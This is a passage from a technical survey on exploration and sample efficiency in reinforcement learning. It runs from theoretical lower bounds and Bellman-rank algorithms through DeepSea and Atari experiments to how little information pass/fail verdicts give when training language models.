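Write $v_b$ for the direction of $b$ and $v_\star$ for that of the secret action. In state $b$, the secret action pays $\tfrac13+v_b\cdot v_\star$. The value of choosing $b$ and then the secret action is therefore

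$$-\frac p3+p\Big(\frac13+v_b\cdot v_\star\Big)=p\,v_b\cdot v_\star .$$

This is exactly linear, because the feature $p\,v_b$ is known and the weights $v_\star$ are the same everywhere. The best action is better than the rest by at least 1/24.

The learner still has almost no way to find $v_\star$, because the costs and the probabilities of the ordinary actions are the same whichever action is the secret one. It learns about $v_\star$ only if it happens to play the secret action, which is one among exponentially many, or survives until the last step, where the rewards depend on $v_\star$. With a survival chance of at most one half per step, it reaches the end of a 50-step episode at most once in 560 trillion attempts.

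The construction has about $e^{d/288}$ actions, which is $10^{15}$ for 10,000 features and 32 for 1,000. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a problem with a few hundred features and four actions is hard.

A simulator would help greatly in this environment, because the learner could place itself at the last step and estimate $v_\star$ by ordinary regression. In the tabular worst case, a simulator hardly helps. Weisz and colleagues' construction is hard even with a simulator, because the differences between actions shrink by a constant factor with each step towards the end. By the last step they are exponentially small and hidden by noise in the rewards. The transitions are deterministic, so this noise is enough to cause the difficulty. If the rewards were deterministic too, an algorithm that Wen and Van Roy published in 2013 would choose badly at most $d$ times.

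### Why supervised learning has no such barrier

In supervised learning, a researcher can score a million image classifiers on the same labelled photographs, and the number of photographs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Estimating every classifier's error rate to within 0.05 takes about 5,500 photographs, ignoring constants. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren (2021) call this data reuse and treat it as the main thing that reinforcement learning lacks.

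A recorded episode shows the result of one sequence of actions, so it can be used to evaluate another policy only if that policy would have chosen the same actions. When the learner picks uniformly at random among $A$ actions at each of $H$ steps, the chance of a match over the whole episode is $1/A^H$. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a factor of $A^H$ in the number of episodes, as in a combination lock with an unknown code.

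Linear values don't restore data reuse, because the learner never observes a value. In a regression on photographs, each photograph comes with its correct label. In Wang and colleagues' environment, the correct label for action $b$ is the total reward from taking $b$ and playing optimally afterwards, which the learner can observe only if it already knows the secret action. A linear MDP avoids this problem because the transitions are also linear in the features, so any observed transition helps to evaluate every policy whose actions share its features.

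### What the general conditions measure

Several more general conditions describe when data from one policy can be used to test predictions about others. Most start from the Bellman error of a candidate value function, which is the difference between its prediction at one step and the reward plus its prediction at the next step. For the optimal value function, this error averages zero, whichever policy brought the agent to that step.

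Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, arrange these errors in a matrix for each step. Each row belongs to a candidate value function and each column to a policy that brings the agent to that step. The entry is the candidate's average Bellman error in the states that the policy reaches. The Bellman rank $M$ is the largest rank of these matrices. If $M$ is small, a few well-chosen policies, at most $M$ per step, can expose every faulty candidate, because all other columns are linear combinations of those policies' columns.

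In a tabular environment, each entry is a weighted average of the errors in individual states, so the rank is at most $S$. The rank can be far smaller than the number of possible observations. If a robot moves on a grid of 100 cells and sees only camera images, the rank is at most 100 however many images the camera can produce, provided the candidates depend only on the current image.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, OLIVE, applies optimism to whole value functions. It picks the candidate that predicts the most reward from the start of the episode and plays the corresponding policy. If the policy earns the predicted reward, OLIVE stops. Otherwise the candidate must have a Bellman error at some step, and OLIVE eliminates every candidate with a large error on data from that step. Without noise, each such failure adds a column linearly independent of the earlier ones, so there can be at most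 $M$ failures for each step of the episode.

With total rewards scaled to at most 1 and $N$ candidates, the number of episodes is of order $M^2H^3A\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For $M=100$, four actions, a horizon of 50, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $10^{100}$ candidates, that is about $5\times10^{14}$. This number does not depend on the number of images and is much smaller than $4^{50}$, but it is still far too many episodes to collect.

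The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how many times a learner can meet a point whose value the earlier points don't determine. It is the length of the longest sequence in which, at each point, some two functions in the class clearly differ despite nearly agreeing on all earlier points. For linear functions it is about $d$. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, apply the same idea to Bellman errors, with policies in place of points. If the Bellman eluder dimension is low, then after a few policies, no further policy can reveal a large error that the earlier ones missed. All problems with a low Bellman rank meet this condition, as do those with a low eluder dimension if the function class also satisfies a requirement called completeness.

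The GOLF algorithm needs about $H^2D\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a Bellman eluder dimension of $D$. With $D=100$ and the other numbers as before, this is 23 billion episodes. The guarantee also requires completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate must produce another candidate. A larger class may violate this condition even when a smaller one satisfies it, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function can break it. In supervised learning, an extra candidate barely increases the number of samples needed, but here a larger neural network could lose a guarantee that a smaller one had.

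Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, take a different approach and measure the trade-off between reward and information directly. Their decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a guess $\widehat M$ about the environment and chooses a random mixture $p$ of policies. An opponent then picks the true environment $M$ from the class:

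$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\min_p\,\max_M\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V^\star_M-V^\pi_M-\gamma\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\widehat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the loss in reward. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the data from $\pi$ would differ between the true environment and the guess, and $\gamma$ sets how much reward the learner will give up for information. A small coefficient means that the learner can always choose policies that either lose little or show clearly that the guess is wrong. Unlike optimism, this criterion can favour an action that is certainly bad but informative, such as the second arm in the three-armed linear bandit.

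Rearranging the definition and summing over $T$ episodes bounds the regret by $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\gamma E$, where $E$ is the total estimation error. For a bandit with $A$ arms, the coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is about $A/\gamma$, so the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a regret of order $\sqrt{ATE}$.

The coefficient also gives a lower bound that holds for every learner. Foster and colleagues use it to recover the exponential bound for linear best values, but for linear MDPs it gives only $\sqrt{dT}$, while the true rate is $d\sqrt T$ (both leave out the horizon). Part of the remaining gap between upper and lower bounds comes from the estimation error $E$, which can be as large as the logarithm of the number of candidate environments. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other parts of the gap but not this one.

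### Why optimism becomes expensive to compute

OLIVE and GOLF use few samples by theoretical standards, but nobody can run them on a rich class of functions. OLIVE has to go through all $N$ candidate functions, which is why Jiang and colleagues did not test it. A small network with 1,000 weights, each limited to ten possible values, gives $10^{1000}$ candidates. A cleverer search doesn't help in general, because OLIVE's optimistic step is NP-hard. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi say that GOLF's optimistic step can't be computed efficiently in general either.

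In a table, optimism takes little computation because each entry gets its own bonus. GOLF instead searches for the function that predicts the highest value at the start while fitting the data at all $H$ steps. Changing the weights at step 30 changes the targets at step 29, and then those at step 28, so the search has to cover all steps together.

Adding local bonuses to a richer class causes another problem, which *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) explains for linear functions. Completeness ensures that applying the Bellman equation to a linear function gives another linear function. But the bonus $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is not linear, so once the learner adds it, the regression target for the previous step may no longer be linear and the regression can go wrong. LSVI-UCB avoids this because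 in a linear MDP the average of any function of the next state, including the bonus, is linear in the features.

### Efficient algorithms and real tasks

Two algorithms from 2026 run in reasonable time by giving up this kind of optimism and assuming deterministic transitions. Both allow random starting states and rewards. The algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues requires linear completeness. For each step, it first collects a small set of policies whose average features can be combined, with bounded coefficients, into those of any other policy. It then uses these policies to estimate the rewards, and plans. It needs a number of samples and computations polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. When there are many actions, it only needs a way to find the best action for given weights. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the case of random transitions as open, except when the number of actions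 is a small constant.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead assumes that the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features. Adding features can never break this assumption. In each episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which it took an insufficiently explored action and records the total reward from there on. After that step it visited only well-explored states, and it never again changes its policy in those states, so the recorded total remains a valid measurement for later policies. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6K}$. In the example with 10 features, this corresponds to 250 billion episodes, so the algorithm needs many samples even though it is computationally efficient.

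Deterministic transitions are at least easy to check. Ke and colleagues note that several standard benchmarks have them, including the pole-balancing task CartPole and Atari games without the option that randomly repeats actions. In the robot simulator MuJoCo, most of the randomness is in the starting position. Ke and colleagues also ran a small implementation on standard control tasks. It is much harder to establish whether the values in such tasks are linear in any convenient features, and Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi write that most structural assumptions of this kind "rarely hold in practical applications".

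Chaudhry and Ren describe an experiment that comes closer to a test. It used features from neural networks that should represent the values of a given policy well, and estimated those values by repeated regression on recorded data. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, this worked best with a million samples from the policy itself. Adding data from random behaviour to those samples made the estimates substantially worse. The experiment concerns evaluation from recorded data rather than exploration, but it shows that good features for the values do not guarantee accurate estimates in an ordinary benchmark.

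The Bellman rank would be difficult to measure directly because it is the rank of a matrix that holds every candidate's average error under every candidate's policy, and a researcher can sample only a small part of that matrix. The part's rank can't exceed the rank of the whole, so a sample could show that the rank is high but not that it is low. We know the camera robot's rank is low because we know how its environment works, but nobody has such a description for most tasks with images or text.

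## Controlled experiments in games and test environments

Nobody can compute the Bellman rank of a typical video game, but researchers can train two learners on the same game and vary only how they explore. Such experiments confirm that random exploration fails and optimism works in environments designed to be hard, but the choice of exploration method often matters much less in ordinary games.

### DeepSea

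*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turned the combination lock into a grid called DeepSea, with $N$ rows and $N$ steps per episode. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and an agent that moves right at every step finds a treasure worth 1 in the bottom right corner. Until the agent finds the treasure, all the rewards it has received favour going left.

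As in the lock, random play succeeds only about once in $2^N$ episodes, while an optimistic learner that knows the grid is deterministic needs at most one episode per untried action. At depth 50, that is at most 2,550 episodes (1,275 reachable cells with two actions each).

A neural network keeps no table of untried actions, so it is less obvious that it can do the same. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, made DeepSea a standard test, with depths from 10 to 50 and 10,000 episodes at each depth. They compared three learners:

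- DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It explores by taking occasional random actions.
- A2C is an actor-critic method, which adjusts its policy directly with the help of a value estimate. It explores only through the randomness of that policy.
- Bootstrapped DQN trains several value estimates on different random samples of the data and follows one of them for a whole episode, which imitates posterior sampling.

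Only Bootstrapped DQN did well, and its learning time grew far more slowly than $2^N$.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) isolates the effect of optimism more carefully. Its plain actor-critic agent could not solve depths beyond about 14 in 100,000 episodes. The same kind of agent reached a depth of about 50 when it received a bonus for actions whose rewards an ensemble of ten predictors disagreed about. The paper's own method, ERSAC, uses the same measure of disagreement but adjusts how strongly the agent pursues it during training. ERSAC solved depths up to 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly as the square of the depth. The plain agent also had the reward predictors, so a lack of them can't explain its failure.

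*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (October 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed by training a single Q-learning network on real experience mixed with invented transitions, whose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The invented data keep the estimated value of unexplored cells high. At depth 20, the network learned the task in 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for a version of Bootstrapped DQN. Without the invented transitions, it never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 episodes. With them, it took 1,925 episodes at depth 50, fewer than the 2,550 that an optimistic tabular learner might need.

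That is strong evidence that the optimism is responsible for the result. But the method draws its invented states from a complete list of the grid's cells, and nobody has a complete list of the possible states for a game with images.

An agent that finds the treasure may still fail to learn how to return to it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), A2C had 12,000 episodes at depth 14 and found the treasure in 12 of 15 runs, yet its success rate in the final part of training was zero. A planner with a table needs only one success in a deterministic grid, because it can then work out the route. A2C has to change its network's weights gradually, which the theory of exploration in tables doesn't account for, and one success among thousands of failures probably changes them too little.

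Experiments in DeepSea also give some support to the theory of linear features. Osband and colleagues tested a learner that explores by fitting its value estimates to data with random noise added. When its features could represent the true values exactly, with a fixed number of features per row, its learning time grew roughly as $N^2$, while the bound for the tabular version grows as $N^5$. When they added noise to the features, the learner still learned with moderate errors but failed with large ones, unless it had enough features to represent the values anyway.

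### Atari at two budgets

DeepSea tests little besides exploration. For a broader test, researchers mostly use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, with the screen as the state and the points as the reward. Agents usually train for 200 million frames. They normally choose an action every four frames, so this is 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 steps, which is less than two hours of play.

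To compare results across games, researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a professional human player gets 1. In Breakout, for example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent with 18 points gets 0.57.

At 100,000 steps, agents still fall well short of people in many games. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports scores for five agents on a benchmark of 26 games. In a subset of ten games, the first nine alphabetically plus Freeway, the best agent's score exceeds the human score only in Boxing, where it is nearly seven times as high. In the other nine, the best score ranges from 0.13 times the human score in Amidar to 0.91 times in Assault. Each of the five agents is the best in at least one of the ten games, so a result on a single game is weak evidence of which agent uses its data best.

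The most informative recent results at 200 million frames are for ten games on which progress has been slow. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent called Wayfarer on these games. Wayfarer learns ten skills, known as options, from the slowest-changing features of what it can control on the screen. Each skill is a policy for raising or lowering one of these features. Wayfarer can choose a skill just as it chooses a single action, and then follows it for five steps on average.

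The table gives median scores over several runs for six of the ten games. Rainbow is an improved DQN, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside that model.

| Game | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,111 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
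| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 33,864 | 5,168 |

Wayfarer has the best overall results on the ten games among agents that learn from one copy of the game at a time, and it performs about as well as DreamerV3, which plays several copies in parallel. The comparison is not strictly controlled, because Rainbow's scores come from earlier runs with somewhat different settings that may have favoured it.

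Comparing Wayfarer with versions of itself is better controlled. After 100 million frames, its median rescaled score was 2.5 times that of a version without skills, though its mean was only 1.2 times as high. Another version used the skills to explore but did not learn when choosing them would bring reward. It did about as well as Wayfarer in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall.

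Better exploration therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement. Lintunen and Machado suggest that skills also make it easier to learn which decisions led to a reward. Reaching the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 ordinary decisions but only a few skills.

General-purpose models have not yet made such specialised training unnecessary. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on a particular game ranked first in 14 of 16 games against models that process images and text. Each test lasted only 30 seconds, so the results provide little evidence about games that require long exploration.

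### Novelty bonuses

Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test of exploration because DQN scores nothing in it. The player has to cross a room full of deadly obstacles to earn the first points. A bonus like UCBVI's should help, but it depends on how often the agent has visited each state, and the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

Pseudo-counts replace the visit count with an estimate. A model assigns each screen a probability $\rho$, based on the screens seen so far. If training the model on the screen once more raises this probability to $\rho'$, the pseudo-count and the bonus are

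$$\hat N=\frac{1}{\rho'/\rho-1},\qquad \text{bonus}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}.$$

If the probability rises by 1%, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1, while both are 1 if the probability doubles. Other methods use prediction error as a sign of novelty, since it tends to be large for unfamiliar screens. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, and Random Network Distillation (RND) predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights.

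By 2019, researchers had published many exploration bonuses, usually along with other changes to the learner or a longer training run. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same version of Rainbow and training each resulting agent for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for all other games.

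In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped a great deal. Ordinary ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. The best result, about 5,000, came from one of the oldest bonuses, a pseudo-count from 2016. (RND was at a disadvantage, because Ali Taïga and colleagues left out other techniques that its inventors had combined with it.)

The advantage did not carry over to other games. In the rest of the games classed as hard to explore, there was no visible difference between bonuses and ε-greedy, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did much better. In the easier games, the pseudo-count bonus lowered the score in every game but one, and ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy. The earlier progress on hard games that was credited to bonuses may thus have come from better learning algorithms.

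An exploration bonus can lower the score because the agent trains on the sum of the game's reward and the bonus, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best for the game. This problem fades in tabular methods, where each bonus shrinks predictably with the number of visits, but bonuses computed with neural networks aren't guaranteed to shrink this way.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found three problems with using neural networks to estimate uncertainty. The networks sometimes gave low uncertainty to regions without any data, where a visit count would still be zero. The random component that represents uncertainty also added noise to the value estimates. Finally, the bonuses change whenever the agent explores, so the network has to keep relearning them, and it gradually lost the ability to do so. In a maze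 without rewards, the agent eventually stopped finding new places unless the experimenters regularly moved some of its weights back towards random values. With remedies for all three problems, their agent did better than earlier exploration methods on a range of simulated control tasks.

Ali Taïga and colleagues' result therefore counts against particular bonuses more than against optimism in general. In 2023 experiments across 57 Atari games, an otherwise similar actor-critic needed about 1.8 times as many frames as ERSAC to reach the actor-critic's best median score. That reduction is meaningful, but far smaller than the exponential one in DeepSea.

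Wayfarer scores 5,108 points in Montezuma's Revenge, hardly more than the pseudo-count bonus achieved in 2019 with the same number of frames. But Wayfarer, with the same settings, also does well in Private Eye and Venture, where the older bonuses gave no clear advantage.

### When random exploration is enough

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property that separates environments like DeepSea from the many games in which random exploration works. They computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, some with tens of millions of states. These were shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 small grid worlds, with horizons between 10 and 200 steps. They trained DQN and PPO on each environment for 5 million steps. PPO is a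 widely used actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can play optimally by following a very crude rule, which is to always choose the action that would earn the highest average total reward if the agent played at random from then on. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

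Laidlaw and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm called GORP. It works through the episode from the first step to the last and does the following at each step:

1. Try every sequence of $k$ actions from the current state.
2. Continue each sequence with random play, repeat this $m$ times, and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence and go on to the next step.

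With $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$, this takes

$$H^2A^k m=H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}\ \text{steps},\qquad H_{\text{eff}}=k+\log_A m .$$

The effective horizon, $H_{\text{eff}}$, is the smallest value with which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. With four actions, $k=1$ and $m=64$, it is 4. For a horizon of 50, GORP then needs 640,000 steps.

In a combination lock, random play after a correct first action still almost never opens the lock, so $m$ has to be enormous and the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. If every correct action earns a point, a few random continuations are enough to tell good actions from bad ones. This remains true if the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode, because GORP uses only the total. Random exploration therefore fails when partial success adds nothing to the average reward, and a delayed reward alone does not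 make it fail.

In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The first 50 steps have an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which, with three actions, gives a bound of about 180 million steps in the environment. The worst-case formula for deterministic environments gives about $10^{25}$. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, less than a hundredth of even the smaller bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO needed across all 155 environments. In the table, the typical error is the factor by which a bound's prediction was too high or low in the median environment. The last column shows how often a threshold on the prediction correctly identified whether PPO succeeded or failed.

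| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Typical error | Success or failure correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $HA^H/2$ | 0.24 | $7.2\times10^{10}$ | 63% |
| Optimistic learner, $SAH$ | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon, $H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual steps | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

PPO succeeded in 95 environments, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. The worst-case formula is barely more accurate. The bound for an optimistic learner is closer in absolute terms but hardly helps to rank the environments by difficulty. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard an environment is for the algorithms most people use. These results don't refute the bound, because it applies to learners that explore optimistically, and PPO doesn't.

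The effective horizon can also help predict the effect of extra rewards for partial progress. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with such rewards. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in the number of steps was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The worst-case and optimistic bounds don't depend on the rewards, so they predict no change.

The main limitation is that computing the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, and anyone who has such a table can calculate the best policy directly. The effective horizon can therefore help explain why a known task is hard, but it can't predict how hard a new one will be. It also covers only deterministic environments and ignores generalisation, so it can't show how many fewer samples a network needs when it recognises similar states.

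### What people know before they start

People learn most video games within minutes, but some of their advantage over an agent that starts from nothing comes from prior knowledge rather than more efficient learning. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance to hide particular kinds of visual information, such as cues about which things on the screen are objects. Some of these changes increased the time people needed to finish the game from about 2 minutes to more than 20. General knowledge, such as the expectation that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, was critical for playing efficiently.

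Changing how a game looks does not change its MDP's states, actions or transitions, so every bound that depends only on $S$, $A$ and $H$ stays the same. The human players, however, became ten times slower. The lower bounds apply to a learner that must handle any environment of a given size, while human players assume that the game resembles the world they know. The experiment probably understates how much this assumption helps, because players of the altered versions still knew what a video game is and that it has a goal.

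The gap between a person's two minutes and an agent's 39 days partly reflects how much a human player already knows, so it doesn't measure the quality of the agent's exploration. A better algorithm could close only part of the gap, and closing the rest would require prior knowledge, for example from pretraining.

The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores AI systems by how many actions they need in unfamiliar interactive environments, compared with humans. Ten members of the public try each environment. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, such as the third lowest if four or five did. A system can't make up for slow learning by taking billions of practice steps during the test, as it can when only the final score counts.

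### The price of a step

More experience can sometimes make up for poor exploration. For example, a standard PPO agent might do well in a hard game after 20 billion steps, 400 times the usual Atari budget.

A new exploration method couldn't explain such a result, but the final score alone would not show how much of it came from the budget and how much from careful tuning. Separating the two would require training the same agent with the same settings at several budgets and comparing the curves.

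A run of that length is practical only if a computer can simulate the game very quickly. A robot that takes ten actions per second would need 63 years. Most game experiments also ignore regret, since losing a life does no real harm and papers usually report the score at the end of training. A method that looks good under these conditions may be useless where steps are slow or mistakes do damage.

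Games are also an unusual sample of environments because their designers want people to make progress, and so tend to place some rewards where a beginner will find them. This may be why the crude rule was optimal in two thirds of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments. Experiments on games can't show how often the rule would be optimal in tasks that weren't designed for players.

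## Training language models: how much each episode teaches

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a lot of prior knowledge from learning to predict text, just as people bring prior knowledge to a new video game. Developers train them on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes an attempt, often thousands of tokens long, and the program marks it as a pass or fail.

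In one respect, training a language model is easier than learning a game, because the next state is always the old text plus the token the model adds. The model has no transition probabilities to learn and only has to find out which answers pass.

### From a verdict to an update

Most developers use a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its simplest form, it works like this:

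1. The model writes $N$ attempts at the same task, for example 16.
2. The checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The attempt's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the group.
4. The algorithm moves the weights in the direction
$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$
where $\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ of attempt $i$.

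If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful solution becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem. The difference between them emerges only over many attempts, as detours also appear in failures, where the negative advantage makes them less likely.

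If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

### The information in one verdict

An outcome with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of information, so rare outcomes tell us more than common ones. If the model passes with probability $p$, a success carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and a failure carries $\log_2(1/(1-p))$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a verdict:

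$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail verdict carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, while each failure carries 0.0014 bit. The average is about 0.011 bit per attempt, so getting one bit takes about 88 attempts. The average is the same at a pass rate of 99.9%, because failures are then as rare as successes are at 0.1%.

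Comparing attempts within a group loses even more at low pass rates. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of $N$ attempts with pass rate $p$ has both successes and failures as $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. For groups of 16, the chances are as follows.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of 16 that give a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
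| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.016% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no success. The model has to write about 1,000 attempts for each group that changes its weights, and a group would need about 2,300 attempts to have a 90% chance of containing a success. A success is usually the only one in its group. It then has an advantage of 0.94, compared with −0.06 for each failure, so the update depends almost entirely on that one attempt, including its accidental features.

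An optimistic learner facing a combination lock uses its failures to rule out what it has tried, but GRPO doesn't keep a record of failed attempts.

### Bits per token

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model trained to predict the next token receives the correct token after every prediction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information. This drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to perhaps 3 for most of training, when the model can already predict much of the text from context.

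In reinforcement learning, a language model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict that carries at most 1 bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the maximum is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that switching from text prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

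These figures assume a pass rate near 50%. At 0.1%, the model gets another 88 times less information from each attempt, so even with attempts of 10,000 tokens, it gets over two million times less information per token than from text. Reinforcement learning provides less information even if we ignore the length of the attempts. For example, if the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%, seeing the correct answer gives it 10 bits, while learning whether its own guess is right gives it 0.011 bit on average.

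A model may also spend most of its training at such low pass rates. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, as trends in text prediction suggest, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10 takes four equal stages. During the first three, a verdict carries at most about 0.08 bit.

Ord points out that all of these numbers are ceilings, and a model may learn much less under either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning. He also notes that much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little.

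### Why so few bits can be enough

The last caveat may matter most, because most of what a model learns from a page of text is unrelated to solving a particular kind of mathematics problem, while a verdict on an attempt at such a problem bears directly and only on that task.

Suppose a model knows 1,000 approaches to a type of problem, only one of which works, and picks one at random. Identifying the one that works takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 100%. At 0.011 bit per attempt, the model needs about 900 attempts, which is roughly what trial and error would take. Teaching a model the 1,000 approaches would take far more information.

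*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a similar bound for choosing among finished training runs. Picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits about which answers the checker accepts, yet the best and worst runs can have very different scores.

Actual training runs are consistent with this. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained small open models for 300 steps, with 64 attempts per step. That gives 19,200 verdicts, not counting groups that the algorithm discarded, or at most 2.4 kilobytes of information. By Ord's estimate, a model gets as much from 6,400 tokens of text, about ten pages. Yet their best method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.4% to 51.8%, a gain that training on ten pages of ordinary text would hardly produce.

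The 2.4 kilobytes don't include the information people contributed by choosing suitable problems. The starting model had also already learned from the output of larger models trained with reinforcement learning, so it probably had little left to learn.

So the argument about bits implies a limit on how far training can take a model from its starting point, and it makes learning a language from verdicts alone look hopeless, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will fail on a given task. Both sides of the dispute also give reason to expect narrow improvements. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives depth in the tasks that developers choose and little breadth beyond them, and he recalls that training DeepMind's early agents on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If the verdicts are useful because they concern only the chosen tasks, we should also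 expect little improvement on other tasks.

### How the returns grow with computing power

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tried to measure the returns directly, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much computing power to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%.

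On a logarithmic scale, the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for computing at the time of use, so the same improvement takes twice as many powers of ten. Ord's rule of thumb is that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as 100 times more computing at the time of use. The training curve for the next model, o3, roughly agrees with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

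He then extends the estimate to text training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. Earlier studies estimated that an equivalent gain from extra compute at the time of use would take about 1,000 times more. He again doubles the exponent, from 10³ to 10⁶, and estimates that one such step would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

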